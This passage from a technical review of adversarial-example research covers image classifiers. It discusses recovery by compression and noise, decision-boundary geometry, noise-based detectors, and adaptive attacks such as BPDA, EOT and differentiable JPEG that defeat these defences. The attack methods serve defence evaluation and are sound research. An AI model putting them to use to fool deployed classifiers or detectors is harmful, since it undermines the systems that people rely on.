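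The two compressors usually came within eight points of each other. The exception was heavy compression of the most weakly attacked images, where JPEG2000 led by 13 points, perhaps because JPEG's block edges had begun to cause classification errors. Doubling the single step from 5/255 to 10/255 lowered the best accuracy and, with JPEG, increased the error needed to reach it. With a step of 20/255, the best accuracy was 36.1%, at the largest error in the table. Because both compressors suit photographs, this comparison supports the recovery window but can't show whether noise would have done as well.

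Recovery also depends on how the attacker distributes the perturbation. Xu and colleagues tested several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 classifier, using 100 images for each attack. The previous section's formula gives reconstruction errors of 0.52 for 5-bit rounding and 1.07 for 4-bit rounding. Median smoothing replaces each value with the median of a 2-by-2 square.

| Attack | L2 size of perturbation | Accuracy with no defence | 5-bit rounding | 4-bit rounding | Median smoothing |
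|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool, which seeks the nearest boundary | 0.235 | 2% | 40% | 72% | 83% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest L2 change | 0.288 | 0% | 40% | 84% | 87% |
| Iterated gradient steps | 0.368 | 8% | 13% | 29% | 56% |
| Carlini–Wagner, smallest L-infinity change | 0.446 | 0% | 12% | 69% | 84% |
| Single gradient step | 0.863 | 15% | 17% | 21% | 38% |
| Carlini–Wagner, fewest changed pixels | 2.103 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 88% |

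Rounding to 4 bits added an error almost four times as large as the perturbation in the second row, yet it restored most of the labels. It did much worse against iterated gradient steps than against the Carlini–Wagner L-infinity attack, even though the iterated steps made a smaller L2 change. This is probably because iterated steps, like PGD, carry the image further past the decision boundary.

The classifier's confidence didn't indicate which attacks would survive rounding. Its average confidence in the wrong label was 97.90% for the Carlini–Wagner L2 images, where rounding usually restored the correct label, and 84.85% for the single-step images, where it rarely did.

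Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast between attacks in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*. They defended two classifiers with JPEG and with HiFiC and ELIC, two image compressors learned from data, and tested them on Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. Against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner attacks computed without the defence, accuracy was at least 97.5% with every compressor. Against iterated gradient steps, accuracy depended on the classifier and the strength of compression.

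*DRIFT* (2026) reports a similar dependence on defence strength for robots. Its attack places a patch in the camera view of models that turn images and instructions into movements. At JPEG quality 75 or above, the patch still succeeded 75–100% of the time on two of the four sets of tasks. At roughly 50–60 or below, it succeeded 0–12% of the time on three of the four. Planning for the compression restored part of the attack's effect.

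### Cases where the kind of error mattered

Dziedzic and Krishnan's result comes from attacks that barely cross the decision boundary, which almost any disturbance can undo. When the simplest defences already recover nine-tenths of the lost accuracy, the test can show only a small advantage for a defence with a better model of photographs. Defences matched for total error can also change an image in different directions, so one may blur background texture while another damages the outline of the object.

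Accuracy on clean images suggests that the error's direction matters more as the error grows. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's figures, 4-bit rounding left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 91.9%, and uniform noise of up to 0.03 either way left it at 92.59%. Their L2 errors, calculated as in the previous section, are 1.07 and 0.96. But outside the range where recovery peaks, rounding to 2 bits left accuracy at 87.4% with an estimated error of 5.3, while uniform noise of up to 0.1 cut it to 70.67% with an error of only 3.2.

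Dziugaite and colleagues had already tested whether the type of error matters, and found evidence that it does. They took the change that JPEG made to each attacked image, shuffled its values into random positions, and added this shuffled error to the attacked image in place of the original change. The shuffled error had the same L2 length and histogram as the real one. JPEG raised accuracy from 23% to 48%, but the shuffled error lowered it to 7%. They concluded that ordinary image processing doesn't simply reverse adversarial perturbations.

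That conclusion is less secure than it appears from the numbers. The researchers tried only the error size that JPEG produced at quality 75, which may have been too large for their classifier, a network from 2013, to handle. They didn't report its accuracy on clean images with the shuffled error, so much of the damage may have had nothing to do with the attack. JPEG also puts most of its error into textured areas, and shuffling spreads it into smooth areas, where it is more conspicuous. Still, the experiment shows that two errors of exactly the same length can have opposite effects on accuracy.

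The attack in the last row of Xu and colleagues' results is another exception. It changes about 2% of the pixels drastically. Rounding leaves such large changes in place and restored only 7% of the labels. A median filter discards isolated extreme values and restored 88%, so here removing the perturbation probably explains the recovery. However, the comparison doesn't match the defences for reconstruction error, and median smoothing also reduced accuracy on clean images more than rounding did.

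*ForensicsSAM* (2025) found that blurring recovered the most performance in networks that detect forged images, while JPEG compression, Gaussian noise and resizing helped only slightly. The paper suggests that blurring suppresses the fine detail of the perturbation. But the defences were not matched for reconstruction error, so the other three may have been too weak or too strong.

Differences in compression strength explain much of the learned compressors' advantage over JPEG in the 2025 test. Räber and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, a classifier that processes an image as a sequence of patches, with iterated steps of up to 12/255. Accuracy was 26% with JPEG at quality 25, 95% with the learned compressor ELIC and 97% with HiFiC, another learned compressor. They argue that learned compressors keep what people perceive and discard adversarial noise. But JPEG used 0.78 bits per pixel,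 about five times as many as the other two, so it compressed the images much less.

At quality 10, JPEG used 0.48 bits per pixel and raised accuracy to 85%. HiFiC reached 82% at its medium setting (0.43 bits) and 70% at its high setting (0.46 bits). JPEG therefore did at least as well as HiFiC at similar file sizes. File size is only a rough substitute for reconstruction error, because a learned compressor such as HiFiC may reproduce the picture more accurately than JPEG with the same number of bits. Having ten easy classes also widens the recovery window, because the classifier can tolerate heavy compression.

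The choice of classifier had an even larger effect. With the same attack and JPEG at quality 25, Räber and colleagues measured 97% accuracy on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but 26% on the transformer. Dziedzic and Krishnan matched errors on one convolutional network per dataset, so their curves may not hold for other designs.

### Removing the perturbation without adding error

A researcher who has both the clean and attacked images can test the effect of removing the perturbation without altering the underlying photograph. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2020) did this in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, deleting a random share of the perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet pictures. For an attack using a single gradient step of 8/255, deleting half the perturbation barely changed accuracy. Deleting 80% raised it only from 11% to 17%, compared with 79% on clean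 images.

This is roughly what Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted-sum argument predicts. If one-fifth of the changes remain, they move a score about as much as a full perturbation of 1.6/255. Niu and colleagues' classifier was 16.4% accurate under a step of 1/255 and 11% under a step of 2/255, so the remaining fifth was more than enough to fool it. Later layers can also amplify whatever a denoiser leaves behind, which *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) calls the error amplification effect.

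Removing particular frequencies was no more effective. Niu and colleagues split the perturbation into coarse and fine parts and found that either part could still fool the classifier. Accuracy recovered to 70–72% only when they removed both. A defence that filters out only fine detail therefore leaves enough of the perturbation to fool the classifier, at least when the perturbation is large.

Added error may explain why real defences sometimes do better than deleting most of the perturbation. After a step of 1/255, deleting 80% of the perturbation left accuracy at about 50%, nearly 30 points below its clean level. With JPEG instead, accuracy was 59.9%, even though JPEG damaged the photograph. Unless JPEG removed more than 80% of the perturbation's effect, its added error must have helped. Recovery with JPEG fell to 22.3% at 8/255, as expected from the recovery window.

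The opposite experiment adds error without trying to remove anything. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) attack the adversarial image a second time. They follow the gradient that lowers the classifier's confidence in its current label until the label switches. The method uses no model of what photographs look like, but they report more consistent recovery across attacks than with ordinary input transformations. It needs a separate detector to find attacked images, because attacking a clean image would produce a wrong label.

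Morimoto and colleagues expect recovery to be hardest when an attack ends far from the decision boundary or forces the image into a class to which the network assigns a low probability. Their results support the idea that many adversarial images lie close to the correct class. But they use a gradient to choose the direction of the added error, so their success doesn't show that random error of the same size would work.

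## Measurements of how stable adversarial images are under noise

The high recovery rates from random noise suggest that the decision boundary curves around many adversarial images. Several groups have studied the boundary's shape by adding noise to these images and recording how the labels, class scores and gradients change.

### What a flat boundary predicts

Suppose the boundary between the correct class and the attacker's class is a flat plane, and the adversarial image lies at depth t beyond it. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the plane can bring the image back. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation s per pixel value, that part also has standard deviation s, however many pixels there are. The noise therefore restores the correct label with probability

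Φ(−t/s),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The result is less than one-half at any positive depth. Stronger noise brings it closer to one-half but never above it.

A linear classifier with many classes has the same limit, and the noise needn't be Gaussian as long as every draw n is as likely as its opposite, −n. At the adversarial image, the attacker's class scores higher than the correct class by some margin. If n reduces that margin, −n increases it by the same amount, so at most one of the two can restore the correct label. Extra classes can only lower the chance of restoring it, because the correct class must outscore them too. However, they also make a vote over many draws a worse test of flatness than the success rate of single draws. If the attacker's class occupies a thin wedge between two others, the correct class can be the most frequent label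 with fewer than half the draws.

Dziedzic and Krishnan restored about 85% of CIFAR-10 labels by applying noise once to each image. If images near a flat boundary can recover at most half the time, at least 70% of their images must have been near a boundary that wasn't flat.

Now suppose that the boundary bends around the adversarial image like part of a large sphere of radius R, with the correct class outside. Moving sideways by a distance ℓ then reduces the depth by about ℓ²/(2R). In an image with 3,072 values, almost all of the noise is sideways movement, and every sideways direction helps. The recovery probability becomes

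Φ((ℓ²/(2R) − t)/s), where ℓ = s√3072.

The table gives the results of both formulas for CIFAR-10 images, using R = 30. This radius is many times the length of the noise, so the boundary curves only slightly over the distance the image moves.

| Depth beyond the boundary | Noise length 1.07, flat | Noise length 1.07, curved | Noise length 2.13, flat | Noise length 2.13, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
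| 0 | 50% | 84% | 50% | 98% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 68% | 40% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 75% |
| 0.1 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 27% |

Real boundaries are less regular than this, but the calculation shows that a slight curve is enough for noise to favour the correct label. This advantage disappears quickly as the attack pushes the image further past the boundary. Stronger noise can correct images that lie further past it, up to the limit of the recovery window.

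### Probing adversarial images with noise

In *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested whether adversarial images are isolated points or belong to larger regions. They made 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers: a linear classifier and a small convolutional network, both trained on MNIST, and OverFeat, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. For each image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that produced a chosen wrong label. They then added Gaussian noise to both the adversarial image and its original, 100 times at each noise level. The variance of the noise ranged from 1/32 to 32 times that of the perturbation.

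Moving all of the adversarial images out of the wrong class took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation, especially for OverFeat, so the wrong regions were fairly large. They were still less stable than the correct regions, because the original images kept their labels much more reliably under the same noise.

The linear classifier behaved much as the flat-boundary formula predicts for shallow attacks. Weak noise returned more of its adversarial images to the correct class than it did for the convolutional MNIST network, but strong noise left more of them in the wrong class.

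When the noise had the same variance as the perturbation, nearly every image tested on OverFeat either kept its label in all 100 trials or lost it in all of them. A single flat boundary can't explain an adversarial image that changes label every time, because at least half the noise draws should leave its label unchanged. One would expect a consistent outcome if the boundary's curvature in sideways directions had more effect than random movement towards or away from the boundary.

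Tabacof and Valle also drew noise from the distribution of the perturbation's own pixel changes, which contained more extreme values than Gaussian noise of the same variance. On ImageNet, this noise changed the labels of both adversarial and original images more often than Gaussian noise did. The shape of the noise distribution can matter even at the same variance, although more label changes don't necessarily mean that more adversarial images return to their correct labels.

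### How class scores drift under noise

Noise changes an image's label only if it moves the image across a decision boundary, but the classifier's scores can reveal smaller movements. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019) used this idea in *The Odds are Odd* to build a detector for adversarial images. The detector uses log-odds, here the difference between the logits of two classes.

Suppose the classifier labels an image as class y. The detector takes the following steps:

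1. It adds noise to the image many times and measures how far the score of each other class z rises relative to the score of y.
2. It averages these changes, then subtracts the average change for clean images with the same pair of classes and divides by its standard deviation.
3. It flags the image if the result for any class z exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set to limit false alarms to about 1%.
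4. It can then propose the class with the largest excess as the correct label.

If the scores were linear functions of the pixel values, opposite draws of noise would cancel out and the average change would be zero. A consistent drift towards one class is therefore evidence of curvature. This drift can appear even when the noise is too weak to change the label.

Roth and colleagues found a strong drift, usually toward the original class. On their most accurate CIFAR-10 network, the detector flagged 99.1% of images attacked with PGD at a limit of 8/255 and 0.2% of clean ones. On five ImageNet classifiers, with a limit of 2/255, it flagged at least 99.6% of attacked images and at most 1.9% of clean ones. Correcting the labels with a second classifier trained on these drifts raised accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images from 2.6% to 92.7%.

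Plain noise was much less effective at restoring labels. As the noise increased from weak to moderate, the probability of the original class rose faster than that of any other class, but on average it never became the highest. The PGD images were evidently too far past the decision boundary for the drift to carry them back, but the second classifier could still use the drift's direction.

Roth and colleagues found that their adversarial images were on average farther from the nearest boundary than the clean ones, at an L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. Closeness to a boundary therefore can't explain the drift of these PGD images. It may explain the behaviour of attacks that stop at the boundary, and *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) uses it to explain how adversarial images respond to partial occlusion.

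They proposed instead that adversarial images lie in narrow cones surrounded by the correct class. To test this, they took many two-dimensional slices of image space, each containing the adversarial perturbation and a random direction perpendicular to it, and averaged the probability of the correct class over the random directions. In the resulting map, the wrong class occupied a cone-shaped area with the correct class on either side.

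Adding noise to an attacked photograph produces the same image as adding the attacker's perturbation to a noisy photograph. Intuitively, the perturbation works less well on the noisy photograph because the attacker fitted it to the clean one.

### Adversarial images that resist noise

An attacker who knows about the drift can try to remove it. Roth and colleagues tested an attack that averages its loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step. On their most accurate network, the detector still flagged 71.4% of the resulting images, with a false alarm rate of 4.5%.

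Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, argued that this was the wrong countermeasure and designed an attack that imitates the logits of clean images instead. For each class, they recorded the average logits of clean images with that label, before and after adding noise. The attack then searched for an image whose logits, with and without noise, matched the averages for the chosen wrong class. They used 50 steps of PGD on a CIFAR-10 network, with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

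The table gives the share of adversarial images that the log-odds test detected with its false alarm rate capped at 5%. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so a noise scale of 0.1 corresponds to 0.05 on the usual 0 to 1 scale.

| Noise scale used by the test | Standard attack | Attack averaged over noise | Attack that copies ordinary scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55.4% | 51.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 48.8% | 2.2% |
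| 1 | 98.4% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.0% |

The first two rows are more informative about the boundary's shape. Noise of scale 10 destroys the picture, so the network's output then depends very little on the starting image, and the measured drift mostly reflects that image's original scores.

Hosseini and colleagues also trained a small neural network to detect unusual patterns in the scores. It caught at most 1.6% of the copied-score images, even at a false alarm rate of 5%. Training it on such images raised detection to 62.7%, but a new attack aimed at that detector reduced detection to 1.7%.

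In a repeat of the cone measurement, the standard attack produced a cone, and the correct class was the most probable for some range of noise, even though the attack was designed to give the wrong class a large score lead. This suggests that a confident prediction isn't necessarily stable under noise. The images with copied scores showed no cone, and the correct class wasn't the most probable at any noise level. These images were nearly as stable as clean photographs.

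Instability under noise is therefore a property of the adversarial images that common attacks produce, and an attacker can avoid it without exceeding the usual perturbation limit. A defence that relies on the model classifying images near the adversarial image correctly works only when the attacker hasn't looked for a more stable adversarial image.

### Gradients and curvature at adversarial images

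Dziedzic and Krishnan looked for instability in the classifier's derivatives. They attacked about 940 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images with the Carlini–Wagner method, set to stop as soon as the label changed. For each image, they computed the gradient of the loss with each of the ten classes in turn as the correct label. A small gradient means small changes to the image have little effect on the loss for that class.

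The predicted class had the smallest gradient for 99% of the clean images but only 1% of the adversarial images. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the adversarial images, the gradient for the wrong class grew while the gradient for the correct class shrank. The labels returned to the correct class early in this process. With much more noise, the gradients for the two classes converged and the predictions became random.

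The anomaly was most common when the perturbation was small. Targeted attacks and attacks set to reach a higher confidence both produced smaller gradients for the wrong class, and noise recovered fewer of the targeted images. The measurement therefore partly reflects how far an attack pushed the image past the decision boundary.

Dziedzic and Krishnan also measured curvature with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Its largest eigenvalue gives the greatest curvature in any single direction. Across 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, it was on average about ten times higher for adversarial images than for the originals.

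Some of that difference would appear even if the boundary were flat. In a linear classifier with two classes, the curvature of the loss is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of either class. This product is 0.25 at the boundary but only about 0.01 where the classifier is 99% confident. An attack that stops at the boundary therefore produces images where the curvature is high.

The largest eigenvalue also describes the worst direction, while the effect of random noise depends on the average curvature over all directions. A large eigenvalue shows that some small change could have a strong effect, but not that noise will favour the correct class. The score drift that Roth and colleagues measured is more direct evidence because it shows both the average effect of noise and which class benefits.

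### Why random noise rarely causes errors

Clean images can withstand random noise much larger than the perturbations that fool a classifier. The flat-boundary formula explains most of this difference. If the boundary is at distance D from a clean image, Gaussian noise of scale σ causes an error with probability μ = Φ(−D/σ). Solving for the distance gives

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ.

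In an example from *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), noise of scale 0.1 causes errors 1% of the time, which implies that the decision boundary is 0.23 from the image. In a CIFAR-10 image, this noise has a length of about 5.5, or 24 times that distance. Most of this length runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label, whereas an attacker can put the entire change into the direction that leads to the boundary. With only three pixel values, noise of the same scale would have a typical length of 0.17, so the difference between random and deliberate changes comes from the number of dimensions.

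They tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise scale that caused errors 1% of the time, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to those predicted for a flat boundary. In one ImageNet picture of a panda, noise with a length of 31.4 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of trials. The formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found a different error only 0.024 away.

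The high number of dimensions can't explain recovery, however. If noise rarely carries a clean image across a flat boundary, it should rarely carry an adversarial image back across it from the same distance. Recovery requires a boundary that noise crosses more easily in one direction than the other. This raises the question of how the boundary can be curved enough for recovery and still fit the formula that Ford and colleagues tested.

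A modest bend in the boundary could be compatible with both. Suppose the boundary bends away from the clean image, so that sideways movement adds one standard deviation of the noise, σ, to the distance the noise must push an image to cause an error. An image exactly on the boundary then returns to the correct class 84% of the time instead of 50%. For a clean image with a 1% error rate, the nearest error is at 1.33σ instead of the 2.33σ that a flat boundary implies, which is a noticeable but not drastic difference. PGD can also miss the nearest error and so overestimate its distance, which would make a curved boundary look flatter in this comparison.

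Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, developed a more general theory of this contrast. They call it the "paradox of apparent stability": a classifier can be accurate and resist large random changes while almost every image is vulnerable to a small deliberate one. In their simplest case, a flat boundary lies at distance ε from an image with n values, and the noise is a random point in a ball of radius δ around the image. The chance of an error is at most

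½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

For a CIFAR-10 image and noise ten times larger than the smallest adversarial change, this chance is about one in ten million, and it falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Sutton and colleagues proved similar results for curved boundaries that don't bend too sharply. The contrast disappears if the distance from typical images to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions increases.

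They also trained separate networks on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Their attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. For each image where it succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations, up to a given multiple of the adversarial perturbation's length, and checked whether any caused an error. At twice the length, at least one caused an error for 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times. For an ImageNet classifier, it was only 2.5% at ten times the length.

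Noise was therefore much less effective than the attack, but it caused more errors than the formula allows. A chance of one in ten million per draw would produce errors in only about 0.02% of images after 2,000 draws. The attack may have overestimated the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were half the recorded one, the formula would allow errors in about 1% of draws, and 2,000 draws would almost always include one. Irregular boundaries could also contribute to the extra errors.

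The two groups got different results from training on noisy images. Ford and colleagues found that it increased both the tolerance to noise and the distance to the nearest error. Sutton and colleagues found that training with even large noise barely reduced vulnerability to attack, and that it caused a large drop in accuracy. The networks and noise levels differed, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

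### The hyperspherical cap model

Yuezhang and Wei use a similar model for the region of adversarial images around a single photograph. In their model, a class score changes far more along an adversarial direction than along a random one. They assume that adversarial directions are rare, so a random change has little effect on the scores, and that an image moving along an adversarial direction crosses the decision boundary only once, at a distance γ.

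Under these assumptions, a perturbation fools the classifier when its component along the adversarial direction exceeds γ. Perturbations of a fixed length ε form the surface of a sphere around the clean image, and the successful ones occupy a cap on that sphere. If γ is much smaller than ε, the cap is wide. It can contain up to (ε/γ)² directions at right angles to one another, or up to 16 for an attack four times the necessary length.

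The model predicts that a perturbation should stop working abruptly when it turns far enough away from the adversarial direction. Yuezhang and Wei tested this on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a classifier without any defence. For each image, they found an adversarial direction with PGD and drew 100 random directions. They mixed the adversarial direction with each random one in proportions α and 1 − α, and rescaled each mixture to the length of the PGD perturbation. Raising α from 0 to 1 therefore changed only the perturbation's direction, from random to adversarial.

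The slope of the transition is 1 divided by the change in α over which accuracy fell from 75% to 25%. The mean slope was 8.9, so accuracy fell by this much over about 0.11 of α's range. A small group of images had more gradual transitions. They lay close to the boundary, and even random perturbations could change their labels.

Yuezhang and Wei regard the transition as sharp and the boundary as approximately flat. But a flat boundary at right angles to the PGD direction should produce a much sharper transition, because random directions in 3,072 dimensions differ very little in how far they point towards any given plane. The slope should be about 64 if the crossing came at α = 0.2, and about 164 if it came at α = 0.5. Part of the gap between these slopes and the measured one could arise because PGD doesn't point exactly at right angles to the boundary. The rest would mean that the boundary's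 position varies with the random direction. Yuezhang and Wei also note that the finite slope implies some departure from flatness, and found in further tests that attacks exploit it.

They conclude that adversarial regions are large and continuous rather than scattered, and that small Gaussian noise therefore can't easily move an image out of them. This seems to contradict the high recovery rates from adding noise, but the rotation experiment measures how wide the wrong region is by changing the direction of a perturbation that starts from the clean image. It doesn't add noise to an adversarial image, so it doesn't directly measure how easily noise can move the image out of that region.

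How far each attack pushes an image past the boundary can explain most of the apparent conflict. PGD uses its full allowance, and Roth and colleagues' PGD images lay 0.37 from the nearest boundary on average. With the curved boundary from the earlier table, noise would need a length of about 4.7 to restore half of the images at that distance. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests, uniform noise of length 3.2 already reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 70.67%. Noise strong enough to undo such an attack would therefore cause the classifier to mislabel many clean images. Undoing an attack that stops 0.01 past the boundary takes far less noise, and Dziedzic and Krishnan had tuned their attacks to keep the perturbation small.

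*FPT-Noise* (2025) measured how far noise moves the internal representations of images in CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. Under weak noise of 1/255 or 4/255, the representations of attacked images moved unusually little, so the paper calls these images "falsely stable". Under stronger noise, they moved much further than those of clean images. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) found the same reversal in CLIP across eight image datasets. Weak noise barely improved accuracy on attacked images, while stronger noise improved it substantially but gradually reduced accuracy on clean images.

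These results support Yuezhang and Wei's conclusion for weak noise and deep attacks, but not for stronger noise. They also depend on how the model was trained. *Beyond False Stability* repeated the test on FARE, a version of CLIP trained on adversarial images, and found that adding noise didn't meaningfully change its accuracy under attack.

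## Attacks designed with the defence in mind

In the recovery tests, the attacker finished each adversarial image before the defence was applied. An attacker who knows about the defence can search for an image that still fools the classifier after the defence has processed it. Such attacks remove nearly all of the robustness of most noise, rounding and compression defences. They are less useful for explaining why the defences recovered so many labels in the earlier tests.

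### Finding a gradient through rounding

The slope of the rounding function is zero everywhere except at the bin edges, where it is undefined. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the original pixels is the classifier's gradient multiplied by that slope, so PGD computes a gradient of zero and leaves the image unchanged. This happens even when a pixel value is so close to a bin edge that a tiny change would move the rounded value by a whole bin.

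BPDA with the identity treats rounding as having a slope of 1 instead of 0. Although this slope is wrong for almost every pixel, it is correct on average, because rounding preserves the mean change across evenly spread values. Across thousands of pixels, enough values cross a rounding edge in the intended direction for the attack to work.

The attacker should use the substitute only on the backward pass. Using it on the forward pass too means attacking a different system from the one the defender runs. Athalye and colleagues found that this made their attack many times weaker against one defence and useless against another.

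### Averaging over noise

Added noise leaves the gradient in place but makes it vary from draw to draw. EOT therefore aims at the average loss over all noise draws n. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from m draws:

∇E[L(x + n, y)] = E[∇L(x + n, y)] ≈ (1/m) Σ ∇L(x + nᵢ, y).

With m draws, the random error in this estimate is proportional to 1/√m, so 30 draws reduce it to about 18% of its single-draw size.

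Averaging also changes which images the attack finds. An ordinary attack can stop at an image that the model would classify correctly once noise is added, whereas EOT tends to find images whose noisy copies are mostly misclassified. Noise does not remove the perturbation, so the attacker only needs a misclassified region wide enough to contain most of the noisy copies.

An image that fools the defence on a few draws may still fail to fool it on average. *Stochastic Security* (2020) therefore argues that evaluators should average a random defence's output over many draws before declaring an attack successful. Published attacks had typically used 10 to 30 draws.

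### The 2018 attacks

Athalye and colleagues applied both tools to defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. They examined nine that claimed robustness against attackers with full access but offered no proof. Seven relied on hidden or unusable gradients. The new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

| Defence | Largest perturbation allowed | Attack tools | Earlier reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
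|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | BPDA | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | BPDA | 80% | 30% |
| Guo and colleagues' strongest transformations, ImageNet | 0.05 root-mean-square | BPDA and EOT | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding, ImageNet | 0.031 per value | EOT | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per value | BPDA | 46% | 9% |

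Thermometer encoding is a form of rounding that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp on the backward pass. Adversarial training, which uses attacked images, raised the accuracy of a classifier with the encoding to 30% under their attack. The same training without the encoding gave about 50%, so the encoding made the classifier less robust.

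The paper that introduced random resizing tested an attack on a small set of fixed resizing patterns and dismissed a search over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step of their attack. It succeeded on every image, with success defined as fooling the defence ten times out of ten.

Athalye and colleagues' results on Defense-GAN bear more directly on the natural-structure explanation. Defense-GAN replaces a handwritten digit with the nearest image that a generative model can produce. They searched the model's outputs and found images that were close to the originals but still fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would leave these images unchanged. The real version searches only approximately and does alter them, and a BPDA attack on it succeeded 45% of the time. An image is therefore not safe just because the generator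 can produce it, although the generator's images can differ from real digits.

### JPEG with a usable gradient

Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, built a version of JPEG that an attacker can differentiate. Most of the steps, such as the colour conversion and the cosine transform, already have gradients. For the rounding step, they used

round(x) + (x − round(x))³,

which differs from true rounding by at most 0.125. Its slope is zero when x lies exactly on a level and rises to 0.75 halfway between two levels. The gradient therefore concentrates on coefficients that a small change could tip into another bin, whereas the identity treats all coefficients alike.

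Shin and Song used this approximation to attack 1,000 ImageNet pictures, then tested the results with ordinary JPEG. The table shows accuracy under an attack with ten gradient steps and a perturbation limit of 1/255.

| Images designed to fool | No compression | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| The undefended classifier | 1.6% | 34.6% | 47.4% | 52.0% |
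| The classifier with JPEG at quality 25 | 62.2% | 51.8% | 46.6% | 12.9% |
| All four settings at once | 9.1% | 18.0% | 23.6% | 27.9% |

The three kinds of perturbation had almost the same average L2 length, between 0.97 and 1.02, so the attacker didn't need a larger change to defeat JPEG at quality 25. But the images made to defeat quality 25 barely affected the undefended classifier, and at quality 75 they did less damage than images made without accounting for JPEG. A likely reason is that they rely on pushing coefficients across the bin edges of one particular rounding table, so that rounding turns a tiny change into a large one.

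Attacking several settings together makes the images less specialised to any one setting. With a limit of 3/255, this reduced accuracy to at most 10.6% at every setting. The effect was larger for targeted attacks, which must produce one chosen class out of 1,000. At a limit of 7/255 and quality 25, their success rate rose from 0.1% when designed without the defence in mind to 69.1% when designed against all four settings.

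Averaging helps only with the kinds of processing that the attacker includes in the average. *MetaCloak-JPEG* reports that perturbations optimised over blurring, cropping and flipping resist filtering but not JPEG compression, so it adds a differentiable version of JPEG to the average.

More recent tests of JPEG give the same result. *DRIFT*, a 2025 paper unrelated to the robot attack of the same name, used BPDA and EOT to attack four classifiers with a perturbation limit of 4/255. Accuracy with JPEG fell to 0% on all four. With BaRT, which applies a random series of image transformations, it fell to between 0% and 11%. The paper's own defence kept accuracy at 51–64%, but its filters are designed to respond differently from one another. This could also make gradients harder to average, so a better search might lower that score.

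### One attack for several defences

An attacker may know that a defence exists without knowing which one. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested this case by designing Carlini–Wagner attacks against each of six input defences and trying the resulting images on the other five. The table gives accuracy on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Images designed to fool | Frequency compression | 4-bit rounding | Singular value compression | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Laplace noise |
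|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean images) | 93.32% | 93.01% | 93.12% | 92.53% | 91.6% | 91.35% |
| Frequency compression | 0.20% | 80.75% | 83.05% | 81.15% | 79.65% | 78.70% |
| 4-bit rounding | 3.85% | 0.70% | 43.60% | 47.30% | 60.45% | 62.35% |
| Singular value compression | 1.99% | 47.96% | 0.77% | 46.52% | 62.87% | 65.75% |
| Gaussian noise | 4.45% | 48.70% | 44.80% | 51.50% | 61.75% | 60.15% |
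| Uniform noise | 3.45% | 30.30% | 30.60% | 30.15% | 48.05% | 51.55% |
| Laplace noise | 3.05% | 23.35% | 24.60% | 23.80% | 39.15% | 46.70% |

Adversarial images made against Laplace noise lowered accuracy under every other defence. They left 23.80% accuracy under Gaussian noise, while images made against Gaussian noise itself left 51.50%. Laplace noise also reduced accuracy on clean images the most, which suggests that it was the strongest disturbance in the set. A perturbation that survives a strong disturbance tends to survive weaker ones too.

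The pattern was similar on ImageNet. On adversarial images made against Laplace noise, accuracy was 0.33% with frequency compression, 4.16% with singular value compression, 18.59% with rounding, about 30% with Gaussian or uniform noise, and 50.00% with Laplace noise itself.

The remaining accuracy under noise is partly due to a weak attack. Dziedzic and Krishnan allowed the attacker only one adaptive step in this test, and with unlimited steps the attacker could reduce accuracy to 0%.

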